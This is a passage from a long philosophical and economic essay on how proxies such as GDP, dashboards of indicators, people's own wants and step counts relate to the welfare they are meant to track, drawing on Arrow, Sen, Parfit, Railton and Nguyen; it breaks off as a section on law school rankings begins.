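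In a National Bureau of Economic Research bulletin, Kuznets defined national income as the net value of the commodities and services that the economy produces. He also told Congress that the welfare of a nation can "scarcely be inferred" from it, according to the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP*. Policy Research in Macroeconomics, a British think tank, quotes some of the inferences he had in mind. People assumed that a 30 per cent fall in national income meant a 30 per cent fall in welfare, or that a country with twice the income was twice as "well off". Kuznets thought such statements needed a "host of 'ifs'".

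The people who compile the figures have agreed with him ever since. The United Nations (2025) repeats their routine advice in a draft chapter of the international rulebook, the System of National Accounts, which says that GDP "cannot and should not be considered a direct measure of wellbeing". IZA World of Labor, which summarises economic research for policymakers, describes GDP as "neutral", because a weapon adds to it just as a loaf of bread does. The economist Arthur Pigou noticed a century ago that a man who marries his housekeeper lowers the national income, because she then does the same work unpaid. An accountant would not call that an error, since it follows from the decision to count what people pay for.

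Even "output" could be defined in more than one way. The Point's *UN takes a step towards ending GDP era* describes a rival Soviet system that counted goods but not services, so a haircut counted toward national income in Washington but not in Moscow.

By its compilers' standard, GDP has not failed when a growing country becomes sicker. But *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, explains that governments, banks and newspapers have gradually come to treat GDP as a proxy for how well a society is doing. They had some reason to, since growth has paid for many hospitals and schools. The world economy shrank in only two years between 1980 and 2025, so anyone who judged by output alone would have seen almost unbroken progress. In Northern America, however, healthy life expectancy stopped rising in the early 2010s and began to fall before the pandemic, while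 GDP per head grew strongly.

### From one number to thirty-one

In 2008 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, asked the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on the problem. Their 2009 report recommended that statisticians put less emphasis on production and more on people's well-being. They pointed out that a traffic jam can raise GDP because drivers burn more petrol. To measure material living standards, they wanted to look at households' income, consumption and wealth, how unequally these are distributed, and unpaid work.

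They listed eight dimensions of well-being, including health, education, political voice and social connections, but did not propose an index to replace GDP. They also wanted separate figures for present well-being and for whether it can last. A dial that added a car's speed to its remaining fuel would be useless to a driver, who needs to know each one.

The United Nations took up the work in May 2025, when its Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed the fourteen members of the expert group. Speakers at an event that October called for 15 to 20 indicators (United Nations, 2026). The group's report in May 2026 had 31, including the homicide rate, the share of people who felt lonely for much of the previous day, and the share of rural people living within two kilometres of an all-season road. In remarks published by the Daily Tribune as *Bring the GDP Dashboard’s indicators to life*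 (2026), Guterres said the world needed metrics that match "our actual goals" instead of proxy measures.

But the homicide rate is also a proxy, for safety, and it is not obvious what the 31 indicators together are proxies for. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP admits that if one indicator improves while another worsens, nobody can tell from the dashboard whether the country is better off overall. A single headline number would give an answer, but the group's members could not agree on one and describe two possibilities only as illustrations.

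The simpler of these starts with household income and adjusts it for inequality. One of the indices they suggest for this comes from the economist Anthony Atkinson, and it requires a decision about how much inequality matters. Suppose that one country has two people who earn 20 each and another has two people who earn 10 and 40. The adjusted incomes at three settings of Atkinson's index are:

| How much inequality matters | Incomes 20 and 20 | Incomes 10 and 40 |
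|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 20 | 25 |
| Moderately | 20 | 20 |
| Strongly | 20 | 16 |

The second country is ahead in the first row, level in the second and behind in the third. More accurate income data would not help anyone choose which row to use.

The same difficulty affects any index that combines income with health or clean air. The UN's own Human Development Index gives equal weight to health, education and income, a choice the expert group calls "essentially arbitrary". Statisticians can instead derive weights from patterns in the data, but this only hides the value judgement. Asking experts or the public makes the judgement explicit, though the answers depend on the wording of the question and on who is asked. Inferring the weights from people's preferences is attractive in theory but hard in practice.

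*Progressing Beyond GDP towards a Multidimensional Living Standards Index* (Samans, Ben Rouin and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless proposes an integrated headline measure. Governments have not yet chosen an approach. A UN paper of September 2026 recorded that some contributors wanted no headline number, others a few, and others a single index. By November, according to the United Nations, Spain and Malaysia were leading talks ahead of negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

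### Arrow's theorem

An obvious suggestion is to let everybody rank the possible policies and then combine the rankings. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of doing this can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of people. Arrow wanted a rule that turns their rankings into one ranking for society, such that:

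1. The rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
2. Society's ranking covers every pair of options and never goes round in a circle.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
4. Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.
5. Nobody is a dictator, whose preference between any two options always becomes society's.

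Majority voting breaks the second condition. Suppose a country can afford only one of three policies, which would raise incomes, improve health or give people more leisure, and that it has three voters:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | income | health | leisure |
| Tom | health | leisure | income |
| Ines | leisure | income | health |

Marta and Ines prefer income to health, so income beats health by two votes to one. Marta and Tom prefer health to leisure, so health beats leisure. But Tom and Ines prefer leisure to income, so leisure beats income. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each voter's ranking is consistent. If the country votes on two policies first and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

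The Marquis de Condorcet discovered such cycles in the eighteenth century, and Arrow showed that every way of avoiding them breaks another condition. For example, suppose voters give two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Ranking the options by total points can't produce a cycle. Now suppose three voters rank income first, health second and leisure third, while two others rank health first, leisure second and income third. Health gets 7 points and income gets 6. If the last two voters then move leisure to last place, income gets 8 points and beats health, which still has 7. This breaks the fourth condition, because income has overtaken health although no voter has changed how they rank the two.

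Arrow's proof applies only to rules that start from people's rankings and use nothing else. It does not show that social welfare does not exist, although people sometimes draw that conclusion from it. If a hedonist is right that a country's welfare is the total pleasure of its people minus their pain, that total exists however people vote, just as there was a definite number of rats under Hanoi whatever the officials counted.

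The economist Ian Little objected in 1952 that Arrow's result was about procedures for making decisions, not about welfare. He argued that someone judging what would be best for her country has only the actual population to consider, so her standard need not work for every set of preferences people might have had. But in 1976 economists proved similar theorems for a single population with varied enough preferences, provided that the standard treats two pairs of options alike whenever each person ranks them alike. To avoid these results, she has to use some information besides people's rankings.

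The theorem is therefore most awkward for people who think that social welfare is subjective, consisting in what people prefer, and that the strength of one person's preferences cannot be compared with another's. They have to give up one of the conditions. A natural candidate is the second, which requires a verdict on every pair of options. If society ranks one policy above another only when everyone prefers it, and otherwise leaves the matter open, the rule meets all the other conditions and never produces a cycle. But it doesn't rank any of Marta, Tom and Ines's three policies above another.

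### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Arrow thought it meaningless to compare one person's welfare with another's. Sen showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) how much depends on this. Suppose that we could measure how well off each voter would be under each policy, on the same scale for everyone:

| | Income | Health | Leisure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| Tom | 1 | 7 | 5 |
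| Ines | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 20 | 17 | 18 |
| Worst-off person | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The rankings are the same as before, but the cycle is gone. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total, would choose the income policy. Someone who gives priority to the worst off would choose the leisure policy, because the income policy leaves Tom with almost nothing. Each has a complete ranking with no cycle, but we still have to choose between the two rankings.

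It is also unclear where the numbers would come from. The economist John Harsanyi suggested that we imagine having another person's life, with her tastes, and ask how we would like it. People do something like this when they decide which of two friends needs help more, but two careful people may reach different answers. If Marta uses bigger numbers than the others to describe the same feelings, and we halve hers to correct for this, the totals become 14, 14 and 15.5, and the utilitarian would choose leisure.

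Sen's solution was to allow rough comparisons. He remarked that we can be sure Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost, even if we have no exact scale for either. If we change the scale by multiplying Nero's pleasure by two or by ten, the fire is still a net loss. For Marta and her neighbours, modest changes of scale alter the result, so a rough comparison doesn't settle their case.

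### Parity and vagueness

Even if we could deal with the differences between people, we would still have to compare income with health. Some philosophers think values like these are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both.

Suppose one country is healthy and another is rich, and neither seems better. They don't seem equally good either, because one more euro a year for everyone in the rich country would not make it the better one, just as ten more minutes of music did not settle the choice for the parent. Joseph Raz and other philosophers conclude that the two options are incomparable.

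Ruth Chang disagrees, and argues for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Take a third country that has the rich country's poor health and hardly any income. The healthy country is plainly better than this one. Now raise the poor country's income one euro at a time until it has become the rich country. Chang argues that so small an improvement in one respect cannot turn two things that we could compare into two that we can't. So the healthy country and the rich country must be comparable, and since neither is better and they are not equal, she says they are "on a par". (Her own example compares Mozart with Michelangelo, by way of a series of sculptors that starts with a very bad one.)

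John Broome thinks that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. At the start of such a series, "the healthy country is better" is true. By the middle it is no longer clearly true, but no single euro makes the difference, just as no single lost hair makes a man bald. On his view, the statement is neither true nor false in the middle of the series.

Broome supports this with the principle that if it is false that the rich country is better, but not false that the healthy one is, then the healthy one is better. Suppose Chang were right that in part of the series it is false that either country is better. That part would surely have a blurred edge, where it is false that the rich country is better and unclear whether the healthy one is. By Broome's principle, the healthy country would then be better, and the edge would not be blurred. So if the edges must be blurred, no such part exists. Erik Carlson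 and other critics reject the principle, and it does draw a definite answer from a small difference between "false" and "not false".

The dispute affects what we should say about GDP. Suppose a healthy country becomes like the rich one, and its finance minister cites GDP growth as proof that life has improved. If Chang is right, the minister is mistaken, because the country is now on a par with what it was, and critics who said life had got worse would be mistaken too. If Broome is right, it may be neither true nor false that life has improved, and so neither true nor false that GDP has misled the minister.

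### When every weighting gives the same answer

Suppose statisticians score a country's income, health and leisure in points, and over ten years income rises by 30 points while health falls by 20 and leisure by 10. To judge the overall change, we choose weights that sum to one, multiply each change by its weight, and add the results.

| Weight on income | Weight on health | Weight on leisure | Result |
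|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | +7.5 |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | −5 |

If all three rows are reasonable, it is indeterminate whether the country has done well, and so whether rising GDP was a good guide. Someone who puts health first can say that GDP failed by her standard, which is a claim of relative failure, while someone who puts income first can say that it succeeded by his.

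Now suppose that a government moves workers from food and clothing factories to making shells, and lengthens their shifts. Shells count towards GDP, so recorded output rises. But consumption falls by 10 points, health by 20 and leisure by 10. If a, b and c are the weights, the result is

−10a − 20b − 10c,

which is negative for any positive weights. When the weights sum to one, the loss is always between 10 and 20 points. The utilitarian and the doctor and the trade unionist may never agree on the weights, but they can all say that the country is worse off and that GDP pointed the wrong way. We could say the same without adding points at all, since any standard that improves when people have more to consume, better health or more leisure must count this as a loss.

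This is determinate failure without a single true target. In the earlier notation, a proxy U fails in this way when U rises while every admissible target V falls. The puzzle's second premise required one function that ranks outcomes, but a set of functions is enough if they all rank the outcomes being compared the same way.

Sen had used the same idea to compare distributions of income. Economists have many measures of inequality, and these often conflict. In *On Economic Inequality* (1973), Sen proposed keeping the comparisons on which a set of reasonable measures agree and leaving the rest open. The result is a partial ordering, like the deed that ranked Ada above Ben but left Clara unranked.

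People can settle more comparisons if they narrow the range of weights they accept, even if they don't agree on exact weights. Suppose a country gains 10 points of income and loses 20 of health and 10 of leisure. Someone who cared about little except income could call this a gain. But if people agree that each of the three deserves at least a quarter of the weight, then none can have more than half, and the weighted total falls by at least 2.5 points.

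In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen extends this to whole societies. He argues that we can compare two real societies without the description of a perfectly just society that many philosophers have tried to give, and that such a description wouldn't help much. We can find out whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Denali without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain. And knowing the ideal may not settle which of two imperfect options is closer to it, because options can differ from it in several ways. Someone who likes red wine best may prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture contains some red.

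The philosopher Gerald Gaus points out that a country that accepts every improvement may rule out a larger one later, just as a climber in fog who always walks uphill may end up on a small hill, far from the mountain. This matters when planning a long series of reforms, but people can still judge whether the last reform was an improvement.

As Sen argues, we can compare two options without identifying the best one. We still need a standard, since we cannot compare Kilimanjaro with Denali until we know that we are comparing their heights.

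### Who decides which targets are admissible

A general might object that the shells kept an invader out, and that we reached our verdict on the shell factories by leaving security off the list. If he is right about the invader, security belongs on the list, and the case becomes like the first one, with a gain to weigh against losses. So agreement among all the weightings is only as reliable as the choice of things to weigh.

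A longer list of indicators has a drawback, because the indicators are less likely to all fall together. If three indicators moved independently, each as likely to fall as to rise, all three would fall together one time in eight. With 31, it would happen about once in two billion times. Real indicators tend to move together, so these figures exaggerate the difference, but a country that adopts the UN's whole dashboard will rarely see everything get worse. Each indicator is also an average or a share, so it can hide who gained and who lost. The owner of the shell factory has probably done very well, and anyone who calls the change a loss for the country has decided that his gain does not outweigh what the workers lost.

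Somebody therefore has to decide what counts, often a committee. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP chose its indicators partly for their relevance to policy and partly because countries already collected the data. Some people it consulted warned against politically sensitive indicators. These considerations are sensible for a statistical office, but they are poor reasons to consider a target inadmissible. A government could also protect its record by insisting that one flattering indicator always belongs on the list.

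A deeper objection is that the word "admissible" brings the true target back. If there is a fact about which weightings are reasonable, then there is exactly one correct set of weightings, and the partial ordering they agree on is the single correct standard. The objection succeeds to that extent, and a moral realist could welcome it. But this standard still leaves some comparisons unsettled, including whether the country with more income and worse health is better off.

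If there is no such fact, the set contains only the standards that some group of people is willing to accept. A critic can then say that GDP failed by all of that group's standards, though someone outside the group may not care. Members of the group don't have to agree on exactly which standards belong in the set. The shell factories made things worse on every positive weighting, so they also made things worse on any subset of those weightings. If security was never at stake, two people who choose different subsets will reach the same verdict, as long as both think hunger, illness and exhaustion are bad. A hermit who fasts and keeps vigil might disagree about hunger and exhaustion, at least in his own case.

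## The man who counts blades of grass: can people be wrong about their own good

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting the blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. He has less of an explanation for this than a hermit usually has for fasting. He supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee.

Rawls thought we have to admit that counting blades of grass is good for this man if he cannot enjoy anything else and nobody can change that. He defined a person's good by the plan of life she would choose if she thought carefully and knew the relevant facts, and this man's plan would centre on counting grass. Rawls expected us to try other explanations before accepting this. Perhaps the man is neurotic, came to dislike company as a child, and counts to avoid people.

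Rawls believed that people generally get more enjoyment from activities that use more of their abilities, so someone who can play both chess and draughts tends to prefer chess. He called this tendency the Aristotelian Principle and treated it as a psychological fact about most people. The grass counter may be an exception, since he can do hard mathematics but would rather count. If he is, Rawls thinks we should still work out what is good for him from his own plan.

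Suppose he has a sister who wants his life to go well. She can't observe how well it is going, so she relies on what he says he wants and drives him to lawns he hasn't counted yet. In the earlier notation, his wants are her proxy U and his good is the target V. Whether giving him what he wants can fail to serve his good depends on what V is.

### Pleasure, wants and lists

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit sorted theories of what makes someone's life go well into three families. Hedonists say it is pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire theorists say it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists say some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and appreciating true beauty.

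Suppose the man counts the blades of grass in a lawn and gets 41,312, but he missed a corner and the true number is 41,977. He never finds out. A hedonist would say he has lost nothing, since the afternoon was just as pleasant. A desire theorist would say he is slightly worse off, because he wanted the right number. An objective list theorist probably won't care much about the number, but will care that he has no friends and uses his talent for mathematics only to pay the rent.

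The theories also disagree about what he could be wrong about. A hedonist would say he is making a mistake if he would enjoy swimming more but has never tried it. On the simplest desire theory, he might choose the wrong park for counting, but he can't be wrong to want to count. On an objective list theory, he could enjoy every day, get everything he wants, and still have a poor life.

In 1974 Robert Nozick objected to hedonism by imagining a machine that would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He expected most of us to refuse to plug in for life. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to suppose instead that they were already in such a machine and could leave. When he didn't describe life outside as grim, about half wanted to stay. So some of our reluctance to plug in may come from attachment to the life we already have, but that attachment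 can't explain why the other half wanted to leave.

Hedonists also disagree about what pleasure is. Parfit mentions Sigmund Freud, who refused strong painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be pleasantly confused. If pleasure is a particular feeling, Freud made his life worse. But he may have made it better if a pleasant experience is one that the person wants to be having. On that view, hedonism is a theory about a certain kind of want.

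### Wants that need repair

On the simplest desire theory, V is whatever the man wants, so his sister's proxy is identical to the target and cannot fail. Most desire theorists have given this theory up, and it is too simple, because people can want things that would be bad for them and have no desire for things that would be good for them. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage will make her miserable. He also imagines that he has no wish to eat pineapple but would love it if he tried it.

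Desire theories have problems besides false beliefs. Parfit imagines that somebody offers to make you addicted to a drug. You would wake each morning with a very strong desire for an injection, which would give you no pleasure but would prevent some pain, and you would always have enough of the drug. If a life goes better the more strong desires it satisfies, you should accept, since you would satisfy a very strong one every day, but hardly anyone would accept. Parfit suggests that a desire theorist should count only people's desires about their lives as a whole, and most people would prefer a life in which they didn't need the injections.

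Getting what you want also doesn't always benefit you. In another of Parfit's examples, you meet a stranger on a train who has what seems to be a fatal disease, and you want him to recover. He does, but you never find out. His recovery is good for him but makes no obvious difference to how well your own life goes. So a desire theorist has to exclude some wants, and it is hard to say exactly which.

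### Brandt's therapy and Railton's adviser

In 1979, the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for whether wants are rational, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind at the times when they matter, without anyone praising or scolding her. A want is rational if it would survive this process or be produced by it. Suppose a woman hates dogs because one bit her when she was four. Her aversion would probably fade if she kept thinking about how dogs usually behave. If so, it is not a good guide to whether she would be better off with a dog.

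Allan Gibbard objected that picturing facts vividly can do harm. Someone who kept picturing what goes on inside other people's bodies might no longer want to eat dinner with them, but it would be odd to conclude that dinner with friends had never been good for her.

Asking what a fully informed person would want for herself also raises a problem. She would not want a map, because she already knows the way, but the actual, lost person might need one. Peter Railton avoided this in 1986 by treating the informed person as an adviser and asking what she would want her uninformed self to want. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and homesick and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make things worse. A fully informed Lonnie, who also reasons without mistakes, would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids.

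Railton's view lets us say that Lonnie is wrong about his own good without appealing to any value independent of attitudes. His good is what his informed self would want for him, and his actual wants can fail to match it, just as a friend can fail to guess which ice cream Ana likes best. Clear liquids are good for him partly because of a fact about his body, but on Railton's view that fact matters only because of how an informed Lonnie would respond to it.

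The grass counter passes the test if he would still want to count grass when fully informed. Telling him about the pleasures of friendship would have no effect, because Rawls has stipulated that he cannot enjoy them.

### Why better conditions should be better

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks what entitles a subjectivist to improve people's wants in this way. If you want to know the time from your watch, it makes sense to replace a dying battery, because there is a correct time and the watch is more likely to show it with a good battery. But suppose the time were whatever your watch showed. Then a dying battery could not make the watch wrong, and you would have no reason to replace it. A subjectivist says that a person's wants make things good for her, so Enoch thinks the subjectivist is in the same position as someone whose watch determines the time.

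Enoch presents this as a dilemma for subjectivists, who think that a person's wants determine what is good for them. Subjectivists would naturally start with the wants people have, but those give absurd results, as the woman and her sweetheart show. Improved wants give better results, but the obvious reason to prefer them is that they are more likely to detect what is good independently of what anyone wants, and subjectivists deny that anything is good in that way. If their only other reason is that the improved theory matches our opinions about cases, Enoch calls the theory ad hoc, since many theories could match those opinions.

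Sobel replies that the extra information is about what the options are like, and that we don't need a theory of value to know this. To find out which flavour of ice cream you like best, an expert would clean your palate between tastes and make sure you hadn't just brushed your teeth. She could do this without knowing the answer or believing that one flavour is really better. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart has a false picture of the marriage, so in a sense she doesn't want the actual marriage at all. Sobel thinks wants based on an accurate picture are "more genuinely for their object", and that this is enough reason for a subjectivist to prefer them.

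He also doubts that anybody chose full information to get convenient answers. Critics often complain that nobody can know what a fully informed person would want, so it would be a strange choice for someone trying to rig the result. He points out, too, that people don't think of their good as limited to what they already want. Visitors to a city, for example, ask the locals where to eat. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

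Sobel's reply works for false beliefs, but they are the easiest case. A person choosing ice cream already wants to enjoy it, so she only learns from tasting which flavour she will enjoy. Likewise, a man who drinks petrol, thinking it is gin, is mistaken about means. These cases don't show that information should be allowed to change what people want for its own sake. Sobel's reply also doesn't support the other improvements philosophers often add, such as calm, sympathy and consistency. An angry man may know exactly what revenge would be like. If we discount his wish for it because he isn't calm, we need another reason to think calm people are better judges.

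Enoch admits that his argument doesn't affect a subjectivist who says she is revising the ordinary idea of value. According to Sobel, most subjectivists do say this, so the argument may apply to few of them. The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks both sides have overlooked how many purposes idealisation can serve in a subjectivist theory.

### Too many lives for one adviser

Sobel's reply depends on what the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast", emotional as well as intellectual, of what each option would be like. Yet in 1994 Sobel himself had argued that nobody could have such a forecast of all the lives open to her. His example was a first kiss. First kisses happen in many different ways, and an adviser comparing them has to know what each would be like. But once she has experienced one, she can't experience another as a first kiss.

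Sobel considered giving the adviser amnesia, so that she lives one life, forgets it before living the next, and gets all her memories back at the end. But it is not clear that she could then compare the lives fairly, or even stay sane. Just twenty choices with two options each would give her more than a million possible lives to remember and compare. She might also see her actual self as we might see ourselves after a terrible brain injury, and conclude that her actual self would be better off dead. We would not normally take that conclusion as evidence about how well the actual person's life was going.

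Connie Rosati raised a related difficulty in 1995. What a life is like depends on the character of the person living it, just as a shy man and a bold one experience the same party differently. An adviser with a settled character would misjudge lives that suit other characters. If she had no character, or many at once, it is hard to see why her preferences should have any authority over the man she is advising.

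These objections are strong against an adviser who ranks every possible life. But Lonnie needed to compare only two drinks, and someone who has been both a nurse and a farmer can usefully advise a person choosing between those jobs. A less ambitious theory could rely on advisers like these and leave other comparisons open, which would give a partial ordering, as the deed for the school prize does.

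### One person, several advisers

Even if an adviser could hold all the information, her advice might depend on the order in which she learned it. Suppose a woman will read one book in praise of solitude and another in praise of family life. If she reads the book on solitude first, she finds the other sentimental and wants to live alone. If she reads the book on family life first, she finds the other cold and wants to marry. She ends up with the same information either way, so requiring full information does not determine which version of her should be the adviser.

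Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that such cases may be common. His argument is about everything a person values, but it also applies to that person's own good. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny machines that bounce light around in complicated patterns. This other self says the patterns are a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and compares them to abstract jazz. He thinks creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether this other self has seen something precious that Carlsmith is too limited to see, or has gone wrong.

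In a more ordinary example, a novel contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She regards that change as brainwashing now, but would regard it as insight after reading the novel. Anyone who defines her good by the advice of an ideal adviser has to decide whether that adviser has read it.

Carlsmith looks for a way to choose among such advisers without making a further value judgement. The facts don't settle whether to trust a person's calm moments or her passionate ones. We might go by what she currently regards as better conditions, but she may be torn about that too, or mistaken. It is also not obvious why such opinions should outrank her other attitudes. If a woman wants a colleague to suffer and also wishes that she didn't want this, she has two conflicting wants, and calling one of them higher doesn't show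 that it should take priority. We might instead ask what her ideal self would regard as ideal conditions, but that is circular, like using the best voting system to choose a voting system. That test is also too easy to pass, since a successfully brainwashed person may well approve of the brainwashing.

He allows that a subjectivist might accept this. Perhaps every plausible version of him would agree that eating as many bricks as he can would be a mistake, even if they disagree about the machines. The same kind of agreement allowed critics of GDP to condemn the shell factories. In both cases, somebody has to decide which versions are plausible, but here the person whose good it is can have a say.

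Carlsmith goes further and concludes that a person's values are partly hers to create. A friend of his was upset that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self's authority. This seems right when advisers disagree about how somebody should live. It is much less plausible for Lonnie, who wants to feel better and so would be making a mistake if he rejected the advice about milk.

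### What explains the list

An objective list theorist avoids these problems because she doesn't need an adviser. She can say that friendship is good for the grass counter even if no version of him would want it. But she has to explain why friendship is on the list and counting grass isn't. If she chose the items because they match our opinions about good lives, Enoch's objection to subjectivists applies to her too.

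One answer, which goes back to Aristotle, is that the items on the list develop human nature. We are animals who think and live together, so knowledge and friendship are good for us. Bernard Williams replied that humans also stand out from other animals by making fires and killing things for fun. We need a reason to leave killing for fun off the list, and if the reason is that it is bad, then human nature doesn't explain what belongs there.

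She could instead say that nothing explains the list. This is a smaller problem than it sounds, because every theory of a person's good has to stop explaining somewhere. A hedonist has a list with one item, pleasure, and may be unable to explain why pleasure is good for people. But because her list is longer, she also has to explain how much friendship is worth how much knowledge.

A more serious worry is that a person may not care about the things on the list. Suppose the sister stops the trips to the park and takes her brother to a book club, where he makes friends by any outward measure and learns a good deal about Tolstoy. He feels nothing for the friends or the novels and misses the grass. It is hard to believe that his life is now going better for him. Railton thought that a conception of someone's good would be intolerably alienating if it had no connection with what that person would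 find appealing.

But the same demand gives a bad result for someone with severe depression, who may want nothing and take no pleasure in her friends. Friendship still seems good for her. A subjectivist can say that she would want her friends if she were well, but then he has to explain why what she would want if well should count for more than what she wants now. More information might not change her current wants. An objective list theorist can say that her illness is preventing her from responding to something good.

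Parfit suggested that each side might have part of the truth. Perhaps what is good for people is to enjoy or want things that are worth enjoying or wanting. This explains what is wrong with the book club. But it also implies that no kind of life could be good for the grass counter, because he can't enjoy anything on the list. His sister would then have no reason to prefer an afternoon that he loves to one that he merely puts up with. A hybrid theory should probably give his pleasure some weight even when it comes from counting grass.

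### Agony on a Tuesday

Parfit described another man to show that wants themselves can be irrational. This man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to those on future Tuesdays. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than a mild headache next Wednesday. He knows that the agony will be just as bad on a Tuesday and that he will be the one who feels it, so more information won't change his mind. Parfit thought this preference plainly irrational, because the day on which a pain occurs makes no difference to how much it matters.

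Sharon Street defended the man in her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. She thinks that if we describe such a person fully and consistently, he is very strange but not mistaken. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a critical blog post, sets out her distinction between two ways of imagining him. In the first, he is indifferent only to future Tuesdays. At midnight on Monday his preferences change, and he bitterly regrets having arranged an operation without anaesthetic. Street remarks that his earlier and later selves are in effect at war. In the second, he doesn't mind the pain even while he feels it.

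A subjectivist can deal with the man who doesn't mind what he feels on Tuesday. If he really has no objection to it, he probably isn't in agony, and there is much less reason to think him irrational. The man whose preferences change at midnight is harder for her. She can say that the operation is bad for him by the standard of what he wants on Tuesday, but he doesn't share that standard on Monday, and she can't say that he has any fact wrong. His plan succeeds by Monday's target and fails by Tuesday's, so this is a case of relative failure within one person.

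Many people will feel that the agony gives him a reason on Monday whether or not he cares. That feeling is evidence for an objective view, at least about pain. It is not much evidence for a long list of objective goods, since a person could think that agony always matters without thinking that the grass counter is wrong about his own good.

### Which targets the theories supply

Each theory gives the sister something to aim at, but they differ in which of the four claims about a true target they support.

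| | Existence | Uniqueness | Determinacy | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Yes | Yes | Only if all pleasures and pains fit on one scale | Yes if pleasure is a feeling, no if it is an experience the person wants |
| Actual wants | Yes | One for each person at each time | Only as far as the person's wants settle things | No |
| Informed adviser | Yes, if there could be such an adviser | Only if all reasonable advisers agree | Probably not | Only from what the person wants now |
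| Objective list | Yes, if some things are good for people regardless | Yes | Only if the items have exact weights | Yes |

None of the four guarantees determinacy, and only an objective list, or hedonism about a feeling, supplies a target that is independent of everyone's attitudes. (Whether there are also moral truths about how people should treat one another is a separate matter, and someone could accept any of these theories and doubt it.)

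The sister can sometimes tell, without choosing a theory, that her brother's wants are a bad guide to his good. Suppose he asks to go to a lawn on Sunday, not knowing that the groundsman has sprayed it with something that would leave him in pain and unable to count for months. The trip would be bad for him on every row of the table, including the second, because he also wants to go on counting in the months to come. If the lawn is safe and she wonders whether he should come to lunch with her friends instead, the theories may disagree. She could still ask him to try lunch once. Rawls stipulated that the man can enjoy only counting grass, but his sister can't know that until he has tried a few other things.

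## Step counts and grades: when the metric changes what people want

The grass counter always wants the same thing, but other people's wants change, sometimes because of the metric they use to judge how they are doing. A relative of the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen planned a long holiday in Europe with two old friends, John and Shelley, and looked forward to museums, operas and long dinners. John and Shelley wore Fitbits, which count steps. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily step goal. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was clear, and they had no similar number for friendship.

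Nguyen calls this value capture. It happens when someone whose values are rich, subtle or still forming enters a setting that offers a simple version of them, usually a number, and that version comes to dominate her decisions without her adapting it. Using the number is not in itself value capture. A woman who wants to feel less stiff after days at a laptop may aim for 8,000 steps, check after a few months whether she feels better, and choose another aim if she doesn't. It would be value capture if she kept walking on sore knees to reach the total.

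In some cases a person's whole idea of what matters changes, as when someone enters a career for the joy of it and ends up caring only about money. In others, the person describes their values as before but applies them differently. An academic may still say that he cares about truth and understanding but judge each of his papers by how many people cite it. Nguyen calls this application capture.

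Something like this happened to Nguyen, who describes it in his book *The Score* (2026). According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, everyone around him talked in terms of the rankings of philosophy journals, and he came to assume that success meant climbing the list, though nobody had told him to care about it. Ten years in, he was so bored with his own work that he nearly left the profession. Instead, he ignored the rankings and wrote about what made him curious.

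The book also discusses fly-fishing, where aiming at a simple goal does no such harm. Someone trying to catch fish has to watch the river closely, and so notices when different insects hatch and that wild asparagus appears for a week in early spring. "Catching fish is the goal—but not the purpose", Nguyen writes in a passage that Brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2026) quotes. A fisherman who catches nothing can still have had the day he wanted.

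Nguyen doubts that better metrics would prevent value capture, because institutions need numbers that mean the same thing everywhere. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only local people could judge its size. A distant official can work with acres, but he can't work out from the acreage how many people the land will feed. Grades, like acres, can be used at a distance but leave out information. A teacher's written comments can give a future nurse and a future journalist different information, but an admissions officer can't sort them in a spreadsheet.

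### Law schools on one list

Nguyen's main evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied what happened after the magazine *US News & World Report* began ranking American law schools. Their book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016) draws on more than 200 interviews with students, deans and other administrators, as well as online discussions among law school applicants.

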